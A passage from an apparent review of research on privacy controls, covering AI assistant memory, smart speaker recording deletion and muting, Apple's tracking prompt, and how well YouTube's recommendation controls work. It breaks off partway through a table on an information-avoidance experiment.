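The conditions attached to the data can matter as much as who receives it. Five of the 12 interviewees were more willing to let a company reuse their information if it removed the link to their identity and used the information for a shared benefit, such as research. Taheri and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tran and colleagues, who gave 300 ChatGPT users scenarios based on contextual integrity. Safeguards such as anonymisation influenced the users' judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness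 did.

### When memory carries data into other tasks

AI memory makes it harder to confine a fact to one purpose. Seven of the 12 interviewees liked memory because it saved them from explaining their needs each time. But stored facts also appeared where people didn't want them. One person discussed a diet with an assistant and later asked where to have dinner with a friend. The assistant replied that the suggestion didn't fit the diet. Another person had researched something for a client, and the assistant began treating the client's details as the user's own.

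Contextual integrity explains the problem well. The user mentioned her diet for one task, and the assistant's memory makes it available for every later one. The assistant is the same, but the transmission principle (the terms on which she shared the information) has changed. The privacy calculus can also count her annoyance as a drawback, but she had no chance to weigh it when she first mentioned her diet.

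Two interviewees said they would accept the assistant reminding them of something they had told it if it was relevant to the task. One also wanted the assistant to explain why it was mentioning it. Participants in Huang and colleagues' shopping experiments similarly preferred relevant memories to intrusive ones.

Eight people discussed an option to choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it. Four didn't want this option, and one explained that they couldn't tell beforehand when a fact would matter. All five who discussed a visible record of stored facts and their sources liked the idea, and one said that seeing what the assistant would save might make them more willing to use it. The interviewer had proposed most of these controls and nobody tried them out, so these responses are evidence only of interest.

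### What people want assistants to forget

Some information is useful in one conversation but unwelcome in any later one. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 examples from 146 people in the United States who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The 15 categories of information include some familiar from privacy law, such as health, sex life, religion and ethnic background, and others less often treated as sensitive, such as loneliness or shame, a low opinion of oneself, and conflicts with friends or colleagues.

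The survey can't show how common these wishes are, because the researchers recruited only people who had already had such a wish. It does show that a broad category can be too crude, since a user might be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology but not that she is looking for another job. Many people also had to reveal the information to get help, for example with a relationship or a legal problem, so advising them to share less would not have worked.

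Xu and colleagues therefore built FENCE, a prototype assistant that lets users choose in advance which categories of information to protect. If a conversation contains information from one of those categories, the assistant can use it to answer but keeps the whole conversation out of memory. By default, FENCE protects all 15 categories and deletes such conversations after 24 hours, though users can change this for a single chat.

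Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page, using invented scenarios based on their own experiences. Twelve found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember, and ten trusted it more. FENCE didn't significantly reduce mental effort, perhaps because participants had to choose categories and check the system's decisions.

Participants' choices depended on what they wanted from an assistant. One person let it keep their professional background so they wouldn't have to explain it again in every chat. Another treated emotional messages like diary entries, which the assistant could answer but should not mention later. A third was less worried about race or religion, because a stranger might know these anyway. The first choice fits the privacy calculus, since it traded some privacy for convenience, and the other two fit contextual integrity.

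FENCE also made mistakes. In a test on 1,300 messages, most of them artificial, the prototype's language model found 82% of the category labels researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it gave were correct. Even a correct label could lead to the wrong result. One participant pointed out that a writer might want the assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past. The same participant objected to excluding a whole conversation because of one sensitive part, since a long chat might contain months of unrelated material.

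## Do people use data controls and sensing switches in daily life?

The people who tried FENCE chose what to protect because researchers presented them with the choice. In daily life, users have to find such controls themselves. Someone who wants to delete what she said to a smart speaker must know that the company keeps recordings and lets her remove them. She must then open the right page and return whenever there is something new to delete. Most people don't complete all these steps, and very few use a control regularly. Many more refuse to share data when an on-screen prompt makes them choose.

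### Reviewing and deleting stored data

A smart speaker records the commands that follow its wake word, and the company stores the recordings. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) asked 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers in the United States what they knew about these recordings and what they had done with them. Half had owned their speaker for at least 14 months. The advertisement for the study did not mention privacy.

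| Step | People | Share of all 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the company keeps recordings indefinitely | 56 | 48% |
| Knew about the page for reviewing them | 51 | 44% |
| Had ever reviewed any | 37 | 32% |
| Knew that they could delete recordings there | 28 | 24% |
| Had ever deleted any | 9 | 8% |
| Reviewed recordings regularly | 3 | 3% |
| Deleted recordings regularly | 1 | 1% |

Most of the counts are calculated from percentages in the paper. According to its abstract, a quarter of participants had reviewed recordings, but the detailed answers imply that 37 people, or nearly a third, had done so.

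Most people who had never reviewed their recordings didn't know that they could. Of the 51 who knew about the page for reviewing recordings, 37 had opened it, usually out of curiosity or to find out what the smart speaker had misheard. One used it to recall the name of a song. Deleting recordings was much rarer, and only nine of the 28 people who knew how had done it.

Greater awareness may not lead many more people to delete their history. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites a 2019 study by Ammari and colleagues in which 26.8% of users did not know they could delete their history. Awareness was therefore probably much higher than the 24% in Malkin's survey, yet only 11% had used the option. Malkin's survey put deletion at 8%, but with 116 participants the 95% interval runs from 4% to 14%, so the difference between the two studies may be due to chance.

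Low awareness extends beyond smart speakers. Most of the Facebook users studied by Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues, and many of the ChatGPT users studied by Entezami and Endres, had not known about the controls they had.

Malkin and colleagues also played each owner up to five of their own recordings, picked at random, and asked whether they would delete each one if they could. Nearly half (45%) said they would delete at least one, but the question was hypothetical, and few participants had ever deleted anything. The survey presented each recording and asked about it directly, while on their own, owners would have had to search a long list. The researchers retrieved a median of 1,850 recordings per person, and participants wanted to delete about a quarter of those they heard. At that rate, a typical owner would have to pick out more than 450 by hand or delete everything.

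Automatic deletion would avoid this work, and 78% of participants said they would be likely to turn it on. Google introduced it shortly after the survey and let users choose to have data deleted after three or 18 months. But users still had to know about it and turn it on themselves. Also, 49% of participants had wanted a period shorter than three months.

People seldom correct the data behind shopping recommendations either. Amazon has a page that explains a recommendation by naming something the customer bought or looked at, and lets the customer exclude that item from use in recommendations, for example because it was a gift. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, describe a 2016 survey about this page. More than 90% of participants knew that they could influence their recommendations in some way, but only 20% knew about the page,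 and about 8% had used its controls. They don't say how many people took part, so the margin of error is unknown.

About two-fifths of the people who knew about Amazon's page had used its controls, and about a third of the speaker owners who knew how to delete recordings had done so. This suggests that a substantial minority of people who know about a control try it at least once. Regular use is less common, and only one of the 116 speaker owners in Malkin's study deleted recordings regularly. In Farke and colleagues' study, 37% of Google users said they would return to My Activity to review or delete records, which was probably too optimistic.

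### Why so few people mute the microphone

A mute button on a smart speaker stops the sensing, whereas deleting a recording removes data the company has already collected. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau and colleagues (2018) interviewed 17 people who used a smart speaker at home and had kept a diary about it. Eleven knew about the mute button, three had noticed a button but didn't know how it worked, and three didn't know there was one. Only two used it, and the more frequent user was trying to stop a child from playing with the speaker.

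Part of the problem is that muting defeats the purpose of a smart speaker, which people buy so that they can talk to it from across the room. Four of the 17 pointed out that they would have to walk over and press the button. Someone who mutes the speaker for a private conversation must also remember to unmute it afterwards, so muting takes repeated effort, unlike a one-time setting.

Neither of the two people who used the button fully trusted it to turn the microphone off. Nine of the 17 said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker. One thought this was safer because they understood electricity but did not know "what that button is doing behind the scenes". Two people discovered the button during the interview and assumed it silenced the speaker's voice, like the mute button on a television remote. Others thought they could turn off the microphone with a spoken command, which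 did not work at the time.

These owners were not especially worried about being overheard. None of their diaries mentioned doing anything to protect their privacy from the speaker, and the six who reported accidental activations found them funny. But several owners who used private browsing on their computers wanted a similar mode for the speaker, which didn't have one. One suggested telling the speaker not to collect any information for the next few hours. Such a mode would solve the main problem with the mute button, because the speaker would stay usable and the mode could end by itself. The low use of the mute button therefore doesn't show that people had no interest in limiting what the speaker collected.

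Malkin and colleagues found similarly low use a year later. When they asked people an open question about how they had protected their privacy, about 5% mentioned turning off the microphone and another 4% said they unplugged the speaker. Some people may have forgotten to mention these steps, so the true figures could be higher.

Few people used a more permanent switch either. Amazon used to let some Echo owners process their commands on the device, so that no audio went to the company. Fewer than 0.03% of customers used this option, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. It worked only on three models, for customers in the United States with devices set to English, so most customers may not have been able to use it. But even if just one customer in 100 had a suitable device, fewer than 3% of those who could use the option did.

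Amazon withdrew the option in March 2025 because its new generative AI features needed to process speech in the cloud. It said it was concentrating on the privacy tools customers used most. People who had chosen the option could still stop Amazon from saving their recordings, but not from receiving them. Low use can therefore make a control easier for a company to remove, even though the few who rely on it may value it highly.

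### When people have to choose

Apple's rules on tracking have produced much higher rates of refusal. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Until April 2021, apps could read this number unless the owner had turned tracking off in the settings. Since then, apps have had to ask permission to read it through a prompt with two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow Tracking". Owners can also block all these requests in the settings.

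Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect using records from a company that buys advertising space in apps. The records covered about 30 billion ad impressions a day in 19 countries. The table shows what the US figures imply for every 100 users, on one day before the change and on one day almost a year after it.

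| Status of the user | Switch only (1 April 2021) | Switch and prompt (31 March 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| A child, whom apps may not track | 7 | 7 |
| An adult who had blocked tracking in the settings | 19 | 43 |
| An adult whom the app never asked | – | 3 |
| An adult who refused in the prompt | – | 30 |
| An adult whom apps could track | 74 | 17 |

Before the change, 21% of adults had refused tracking. Afterwards, 78% had refused it in one way or the other. The share of Apple users whom apps could track fell in all 19 countries, by 24 to 59 percentage points. On Android phones, that share stayed at about 94% throughout, so a general change in attitudes to tracking is unlikely to explain these results.

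These percentages give more weight to people who see more ads, because the researchers counted ad impressions rather than people. Someone who plays free games all evening counts for much more than someone who opens one app a day.

The prompt made such a difference because it removed most of the work of refusing. When the switch is in a menu, people who do nothing keep sharing data, whether they are happy to share it, have never heard of the switch or plan to look for it later. They can't overlook a prompt, and refusing takes no more effort than agreeing. The refusal rate for a menu switch therefore measures awareness and effort as well as preference, while the rate for a prompt mostly measures how people respond to that particular question.

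For the same reason, the 21% who used the old switch are not comparable with the 64% who refused when the prompt appeared. The 21% is a share of all adults, while the 64% excludes everyone who had blocked requests in the settings, who are probably the people most opposed to tracking. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on who is counted. In March 2022, 36% of the people who saw a prompt allowed tracking, but they made up only 17% of all users.

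Cookie banners show the same problem, because people can often ignore them. Kraft and colleagues cite experiments by Utz and colleagues (2019) on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. Depending on the banner's design, only 4% to 42% of visitors responded to it. Of those who responded, 67% to 83% accepted cookies. A shop could therefore truthfully report a high rate of consent even though most visitors never gave it.

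Figures from advertising companies suggest that the share of people who allow tracking when an app asks has changed little since 2022. Adjust, which measures app advertising, reported an average of 35% for the second quarter of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report* gives 38% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. Adjust suggested that apps had improved their prompts and users had grown more familiar with them.

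The rise may have another cause. Kraft and colleagues found that where more people had blocked all requests in the settings, the remaining people were more likely to agree to an app's request. If the most reluctant users gradually block all requests, they drop out of the count, and the acceptance rate rises even though nobody has become more willing to share data.

It is unclear how many people block all requests. In *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, Rosenfelder estimates that only 10% to 12% of users actively do so, compared with 46% of American adults in Kraft's data. Rosenfelder works for AppsFlyer, another advertising measurement company, and the page isn't limited to the United States. Weighting by ad impressions may also explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large for either figure to be a reliable estimate for the typical iPhone owner. The two sources are much closer on how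 people respond when they see the prompt. Rosenfelder reports that 40% of them allow tracking.

Rosenfelder also found that people allowed tracking more often when an app delayed the request (45% compared with 36%), and attributes this to trust that grows with use. But people who dislike an app may delete it before a delayed request appears, which would raise the rate even if nobody's trust grew.

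About half of the people in Kobsa and Knijnenburg's phone experiment allowed access to their location, but they were answering a single request from an unfamiliar app. The experiment can't show how many people would have switched location off in their settings, or how many who agreed would later have changed their minds.

### How the prompt is worded

The design of a permission prompt clearly accounts for some refusals, so refusal rates don't only reflect what people want. When Apple asks for permission to personalise ads in its own apps, its prompt doesn't describe the practice as tracking, unlike the prompt that other companies' apps must use. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed one of the two prompts to 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain. The tracking prompt lowered the share who agreed by 12.4 percentage points. Participants were answering a survey, so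 the effect on real phones could be larger or smaller.

Competition authorities have objected to Apple's design as well. In March 2025, France's authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had introduced the prompt. Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025) explains that agreeing in Apple's prompt doesn't count as valid consent under data protection law, so apps have to display a second window. People can refuse tracking in one step but must confirm their consent in the second window. France's data protection regulator said small changes to the prompt would make the second window unnecessary without weakening people's privacy.

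Germany's competition authority closed a similar investigation in August 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Apple agreed to remove discouraging language and symbols from the prompts for other companies' apps and to make them visually neutral. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes. If more people then allow tracking, the new wording will be the most likely reason, and the size of the increase will suggest how much the old prompt influenced them.

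### Feeds that don't use a profile

The campaign group Bits of Freedom brought a case against Meta in Amsterdam, and the court ruled that Meta must preserve users' choice of a chronological feed. According to Fabbri, this was the first time a court applied the Digital Services Act's rules on the transparency and control of recommenders.

The case shows the obstacles people faced, but not how many wanted a feed without profiling. Usage records from before the ruling would not settle this either, because someone who selected the chronological feed every morning but lost it whenever she opened reels (short videos) would appear mostly as a user of the profiled feed.

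Researchers could estimate how much the old design held people back by comparing Dutch users' choices before and after Meta changed its apps with choices in a country where the apps stayed the same. They would have to count the people who selected the feed as well as the time spent on it, because making the choice last increases that time even if no more people select the feed.

### Eleven changes per person in 53 days

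A small field trial gives a better view of repeated use. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 people in six countries a working film recommender with 8,807 titles to use for 53 days. Each person's viewing history stayed on their device. The device trained a copy of the recommendation model on that history and sent only the model changes to a central server, which combined them with everyone else's.

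Participants could switch at any time between ordinary personalised suggestions and a more varied list, in which 60% of the films came from a mix of genres. They could tell the system not to recommend a film again, ask why it had suggested one, or stop their device from contributing to the shared model. A settings panel let them change what the screen displayed.

Together they changed the settings 248 times, which is about 11 changes per person, or one every five days. They also rejected at least 79 films with "don't recommend again", between three and four each. This is far more activity than one would expect from the surveys of speaker owners. It shows that at least some people will return to controls that are easy to reach and have a visible effect.

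However, the paper doesn't report how the changes were spread among participants. If five people had made 40 changes each, the other 17 would have averaged fewer than three. It also doesn't report whether people kept adjusting the settings throughout the trial or mostly explored them in the first few days. The participants knew they were in a study, and the controls were a main feature of the system, whereas most people open a video app to watch something.

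The total of 248 changes also covers many settings that don't affect what the system does with people's data, such as hiding a chart or turning off an explanation. The paper gives no separate count for the option to stop contributing to the shared model, so we can't tell from the total how often people used the trial's most direct control over sharing.

Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalised suggestions when they have a choice, because participants clicked on 65.4% of the personalised suggestions and 62.1% of those in the varied list. This is weak evidence. The trial collected data on 1,867 recommendations, and even if these were split evenly between the two lists, a gap this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Clicks also don't measure which list people chose. Someone might choose to keep the varied list on for weeks but click on fewer of its films because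 more of them were unfamiliar. To show which list people preferred, the researchers would need to report how long each participant kept each one switched on.

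## Does editing or deleting data change the recommendations, and can users tell?

Participants in the film trial blocked single films, which is simple, but people who delete a search or dislike a video often want to see less of a whole subject. Two large tests on YouTube found that such controls change the recommendations by between about a tenth and almost nine-tenths, depending on the button and how people use it. Users can't easily judge the effect, because a control that does nothing can feel about as good as one that works.

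### Why deleting a record may change nothing

Suppose a woman searches a map app for vegan restaurants, taps three of the results and later deletes the search. The record of her taps remains, and it contains much of the same information.

In an invented example, an app starts by assuming that 5% of its users are vegan, which is odds of 1 to 19. A search for vegan restaurants multiplies those odds by ten, and each tap on a vegan restaurant multiplies them by four. If a user searches once, taps three vegan restaurants and then deletes the search, the taps still give odds of 64 to 19, or a 77% chance that she is vegan.

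| What the app still holds | Its estimate that she is vegan |
|---|---|
| The search and three taps | 97% |
| Three taps | 77% |
| Two taps | 46% |
| Nothing | 5% |

If the app favours vegan places whenever its estimate is above 50%, deleting the search leaves her suggestions unchanged. She might think the delete button is broken, although deleting one of the taps as well would have changed the list.

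Her suggestions could also stay the same after she deleted all four records. If the app had already saved the guess "probably vegan" in her profile, it would remain until the app recalculated it. The company may also have used her search to train its recommendation model, and deleting the search doesn't change a model already trained on it. Her search makes little difference to a model trained on millions of people. But the model has also learned from other people's data, which she can't delete, that people who like one of these restaurants tend to like certain others. A single new tap could therefore bring back much of the old list.

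YouTube extrapolates from the channels a user has watched to similar ones. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch 40 videos from left-leaning American political channels. Afterwards, 28% of their homepage recommendations came from such channels: 2% from channels the accounts had watched and 26% from similar channels that were new to them.

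### What YouTube's buttons remove

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the largest test of YouTube's controls, an experiment with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran it from December 2021 to June 2022.

For Mozilla's study *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every YouTube video. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Clicking the button sent YouTube a different signal in each of four groups ("Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history") and no signal in the fifth.

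The researchers then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. Research assistants judged whether the videos in about 40,000 of these pairs were too similar, and a machine-learning model estimated the answer for the rest. When the button sent nothing, about 2.3% of pairs were too similar. Even at that rate, someone who has rejected dozens of videos could still see unwanted ones often, because each new recommendation forms a pair with every video the person has rejected.

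Liu and colleagues ran their automated accounts in August 2022. Each of the 139 accounts that completed the test watched 40 videos on one subject: the alt-right, antitheism (active criticism of religion), left-wing politics or right-wing politics. It then carried out one action 40 times, such as deleting the latest video from its history or clicking "Not interested" whenever the subject appeared on its homepage. The researchers also surveyed American adults about the same buttons and asked those who had used them how well they worked.

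The table compares the two tests with the survey. The Mozilla figures come from Mozilla's summary page, also called *Does this button work?*, and cover pairs the researchers had picked as likely to be similar.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating, from 1 to 5 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
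| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |

All four controls had some effect in both tests, but "Not interested" ranked last in Mozilla's test and first in the test with automated accounts. The most likely reason is that the automated accounts clicked it repeatedly on a single subject and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they happened to dislike and kept using YouTube, so their later viewing could cancel out the signal. The tests also measured different things, since two videos can be on the same subject without being very similar.

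"Not interested" therefore seems to work for people who use it many times in a row but do little for those who click it occasionally. Most people probably use it more like Mozilla's volunteers did.

Deleting history worked well on average in the automated test, but not for every subject. Videos about the alt-right and left-wing politics disappeared from the homepage, and right-wing politics fell from 24% to 4%. Antitheism fell only from 32% to 24%, a change that was not statistically significant. The accounts had deleted about as many antitheist videos as they had watched, but most of those still recommended came from the same channels as the deleted ones. These figures are rough because each is based on five accounts with ten recommendations apiece, and the test can't show why deletion failed.

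"Don't recommend channel" mostly worked. In the automated test, videos from blocked channels made up at most 2% of the homepage afterwards, while those from other channels on the same subject still made up 16% to 24%. Among Mozilla's volunteers, the share of recommendations from a rejected video's channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Some people may have brought a channel back by watching it again, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

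The controls had less effect on the videos YouTube suggests beside the one playing. Mozilla found a smaller improvement there than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant improvement from any control. In the automated test, the video on the screen was always about the unwanted subject, so YouTube could choose similar videos without using the account's history. Similarly, a woman who has deleted all data about her diet will still see vegan places suggested on a vegan restaurant's page.

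### YouTube's reply, and a later test of TikTok

YouTube said Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. According to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, a spokeswoman said viewers can block a video or channel but not a whole topic or speaker, because filtering out entire viewpoints could create echo chambers. She added that the volunteers did not represent YouTube's users, and that the company's own surveys showed people were generally satisfied with their recommendations.

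The point about topics is fair for "Don't recommend channel", whose label refers only to a single channel. It is weaker for "Not interested", because pressing that button repeatedly removed almost nine-tenths of the videos on a subject from the homepage, which shouldn't happen if it applied only to single videos. The sample was unusual, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people, but this doesn't explain the differences between the groups, because the researchers assigned volunteers to them at random. General satisfaction is also irrelevant, since people can like most of their recommendations and still be unable to remove the ones they dislike.

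Both tests are more than four years old, and YouTube may have changed its system since. Newer research suggests that the problem also exists on TikTok. Northeastern Global News (2026) reported in June that Northeastern University researchers had found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button "doesn't always work as advertised".

### Controls that do nothing

The users in Liu's survey ranked the four controls in almost the same order that Mozilla found in its experiment, so their impressions had some basis. But we can't conclude from a good rating that a control works, because people also rate ineffective controls highly.

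In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied controls on an experimental social media feed through interviews and an online study. Some people had working controls, and others had controls that behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not change as they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random.

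The researchers called this a placebo effect. Later work suggests it is smaller than it first appeared. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in 2023 with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no control, some had a slider that sorted posts by popularity, and some had an identical slider that only shuffled them.

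The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale in the original study, but the largest difference between any two groups in the new study was about 0.13 points. Hsu and colleagues found similar results in a follow-up with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds.

One possible reason is that the 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, so even a random slider gave people more to read. In the later experiment, people could scroll down for more. If this is right, part of the original effect wasn't a placebo effect, because the slider was useful even though it didn't do what it was labelled to do.

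The later experiment still gives reason not to rely on users' ratings of control. Fewer than a third of the people with a slider used it, and those who did felt slightly more in control. Using the fake slider raised the odds of a high control rating by about 50%, and using the real one raised them by about 30%. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the fake slider did better, but it was clearly impossible to tell from the ratings which slider worked. Participants also gave the TikTok mock-up described earlier high ratings for control, although its sliders changed nothing.

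Ofcom (2025), Britain's communications regulator, tested user controls with children. Almost all the children said the controls made them feel in control. In a test feed, 29% disliked at least one post and 5% clicked "Not interested". Children expected these buttons to reduce that type of content, but their answers don't show whether the buttons would do so on a real platform.

The effect of deleting data is even harder for users to judge than the effect of a slider. A slider rearranges the posts at once, but Hsu and colleagues point out that a setting that deletes personal data may never give any feedback. Feeds also change on their own. In the automated YouTube test, the unwanted subject's share rose by an average of 32% in accounts that only refreshed the homepage. But among Mozilla's volunteers, unwanted videos generally became rarer as the weeks passed, and the effect of the buttons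 did not change significantly.

A person who deletes a video and sees fewer like it a month later may credit the deletion for a change that would have happened anyway. Someone who sees more of them may think the deletion failed, even if it slowed the increase. To identify the deletion's effect, they would need a second account with the same history and no deletions. Researchers can set up this comparison, but ordinary users have only one feed.

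### What people think deletion does

Without a comparison, people develop their own theories of how recommendations work. Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020), in *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, interviewed ten regular Netflix users in summer 2019 and asked them to draw how its recommendations work. The drawings ranged from flow charts to a monster with tentacles, but all ten users described the same four steps: Netflix collects data, builds a profile from it, compares that profile with other profiles or films with other films, and picks something to recommend.

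This outline is reasonable, and it suggests why deletion might fail, since removing a film from the history need not remove it from the profile. But the participants were unsure about the details. One woman said, "I don't know which data they have of me." She also believed that Netflix took into account what her friends watched, through a link with Facebook, which would give her little reason to expect much from deleting her own history.

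Many participants felt they had little or no control, although they knew they could rate films with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One took responsibility, saying that if he disliked Adam Sandler but kept watching his films, he couldn't be surprised when Netflix offered more. He was probably right that what people watch can outweigh what they say they like, but Vaccaro's participants also blamed themselves when the control they were using was random.

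For a larger study, *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people recruited through Reddit, who probably knew more about technology than most people. Some deleted searches or videos because they assumed that the system used these to choose new recommendations. Others tried to avoid creating misleading records. For example, one person without a cat avoided searching for cat food for a friend.

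One YouTube user's account shows how hard it is to learn from experience which controls work. The user deleted past searches, unsubscribed from channels and removed videos from the "watch later" list, and estimated that all this helped "by 50 % maybe". Elsewhere in the interview, the same person said that deleting the search history "doesn't help really" and that the other two steps made the difference. That may be true, but someone who takes all three steps together can't know which one worked.

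Mozilla's volunteers also used trial and error. According to Engadget, some logged out or used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to keep the videos they watched from affecting their recommendations. This takes more effort than pressing a button, but if YouTube never connects a video with the account, the user doesn't have to rely on a deletion reaching every profile and model that used the video.

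Some of Ghori's participants also believed that deleting their activity, turning off data collection or using another account would keep their information private. These beliefs can be too optimistic, since turning off collection may leave the old record in place, as with Google's history settings. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which some Facebook users thought that opting out of personalised advertising also stopped the company from tracking them. A change in recommendations could strengthen such beliefs, because a cleaner feed looks like evidence that the data has gone.

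Many people never test whether deleting data changes their recommendations. In Liu's survey, weighted to match American adults who use YouTube, only 51% knew they could delete a video from their history. About half of those who knew and had received unwanted recommendations had tried deletion as a remedy. The least known control was "Don't recommend channel", at 35%, although the people who had used it rated it highest.

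### When editing makes suggestions worse

A control can also work as intended and still make recommendations worse. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, built YourNews, a news service that let readers view and edit the profile of interests behind their recommendations. Readers liked the transparency and control, and they trusted the system more, but the recommendations got worse.

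Linden (2007, *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization*) quotes the paper's conclusion that "all objective performance parameters are lower on average" for the editable version. These parameters included the quality of the system's recommendations and the precision and recall of the information collected with it. Precision is the share of the collected material that is relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant material that was collected. The researchers had expected editing to help, though the lower average doesn't mean that every reader's edits did harm. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007, *NewsMe*) tested a similar service at the same university and also concluded that people should edit their profiles with caution.

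One cause may be that users delete keywords that partly reflect their interests. A reader who is tired of a presidential race might delete "election" from her profile and then miss stories about her local council, which she does want to read. She would be judging the word by the last few headlines, although the software had added it based on everything she had read.

Other edits should improve recommendations. Ghori's participants described recommendations based on accidental clicks, interests they had since lost and the tastes of a relative who shared their Netflix account. Deleting this misleading data gives the system a more accurate record of the person's interests. Whether editing improves recommendations therefore probably depends on how often people correct mistakes and how often they delete useful information. The effect may differ in current systems, which have far more data about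 each person than a news service did in 2007.

The YouTube tests don't settle this, because they measured how much unwanted material disappeared, not whether people liked what replaced it. Giving more feedback did not seem to discourage people from watching YouTube, though. Volunteers who had Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about twice as often as those who didn't (80 signals per 1,000 videos compared with 37) and watched no less. The difference in feedback was statistically significant only when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

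### Memories that users did not write

AI assistants store much of their information about a user in plain sentences, which may make editing easier. A person can read "is vegan" and delete it, whereas a video recommender may represent the same guess as a string of numbers. But users have to check sentences they mostly did not ask for. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memory entries without any detected request. Of the 65 people who had entries, only 25 had ever asked ChatGPT to remember or change something.

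The researchers also used a language model to classify the entries. It labelled 52% as containing psychological information, such as goals, beliefs or feelings; one entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. It labelled 28% as personal data under the GDPR and 7% as belonging to the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are approximate, since the model's legal labels matched those of human readers only 74% of the time. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user asks.

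The researchers found that 84% of entries had a direct basis in what the user had written, so users who review their memories should find more to remove than to correct. As with the deleted search, removing an entry may not stop the assistant from drawing the same conclusion. If someone deletes the entry about fear of failure, the assistant could infer it again from the original chat, if that remains, or perhaps from other entries about missed promotions or a dreaded interview.

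Dash and colleagues therefore tried to stop sensitive memories from forming, which avoids the need to find and delete every copy of a fact later. Their prototype, Attribution Shield, predicts what an assistant might infer from a message, warns the user and suggests a different wording. More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user, and by an automatic measure of similarity, they largely kept their original meaning. The test used stored messages, so it doesn't show whether people would accept the new wording or get equally useful answers.

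## Why do some people refuse to look, and what changes that?

Warnings and delete buttons help only people willing to read and use them. Many people have never heard of the data controls they have, but the participants in Grenoble had theirs in front of them. Most still declined control, and some did not even want to see their data.

People may refuse to look at their data for at least five reasons: they find it uncomfortable, believe that control is pointless, want to avoid the effort, trust the company, or have judged that little is at stake. Each reason implies a different way to change their minds.

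| Reason for declining | If controls become easier | If the data becomes more visible | If the stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | Little change | They may look away even more | Unclear, since there is more reason to look but also more to dread |
| Resignation | Little change, unless they see that the controls work | Little change, since they assume the company has everything | More frustration, but little action |
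| Effort | They use the controls more | They act if the data appears where they already are | They act once it seems worth the trouble |
| Trust in the company | Little change | They act if they see something that breaks their trust | They act if they blame the company |
| Little at stake | Little change | They act if the data is more sensitive than they thought | They act |

A person who refuses to look can have several of these reasons at once and often can't say which matters most. Experiments can sometimes separate the reasons.

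### Hiding the consequence behind a click

People sometimes avoid free information even when their health depends on it. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, cites a study of drug users at risk of HIV in which 27% of those tested never returned for the result. Svirsky tested whether people avoid information about their privacy in the same way, and published the final version of the experiment as *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022).

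Participants on Mechanical Turk took a short paid survey about their health and finances. Beforehand, they chose between a 2-cent bonus and a 52-cent bonus. One bonus came with "high privacy", meaning they answered anonymously. The other came with "low privacy", meaning they had to log in with Facebook, which gave the researcher their name, profile picture, gender and email address.

Svirsky randomly varied whether people could see which bonus came with which setting. One group saw this immediately. The other had to click a button to see it, which was free and revealed the answer at once. People in the second group knew there was a 50% chance that they would have to give up their anonymity to get the larger bonus.

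For half of the participants, the larger bonus came with high privacy. They did not have to choose between money and privacy, so Svirsky left them out of the main analysis. The table shows what the others did, using figures from the 2019 revision of the working paper.

| | Setting shown (117 people) | Setting hidden behind a click (130 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their Facebook profile private | 64% | 40% |
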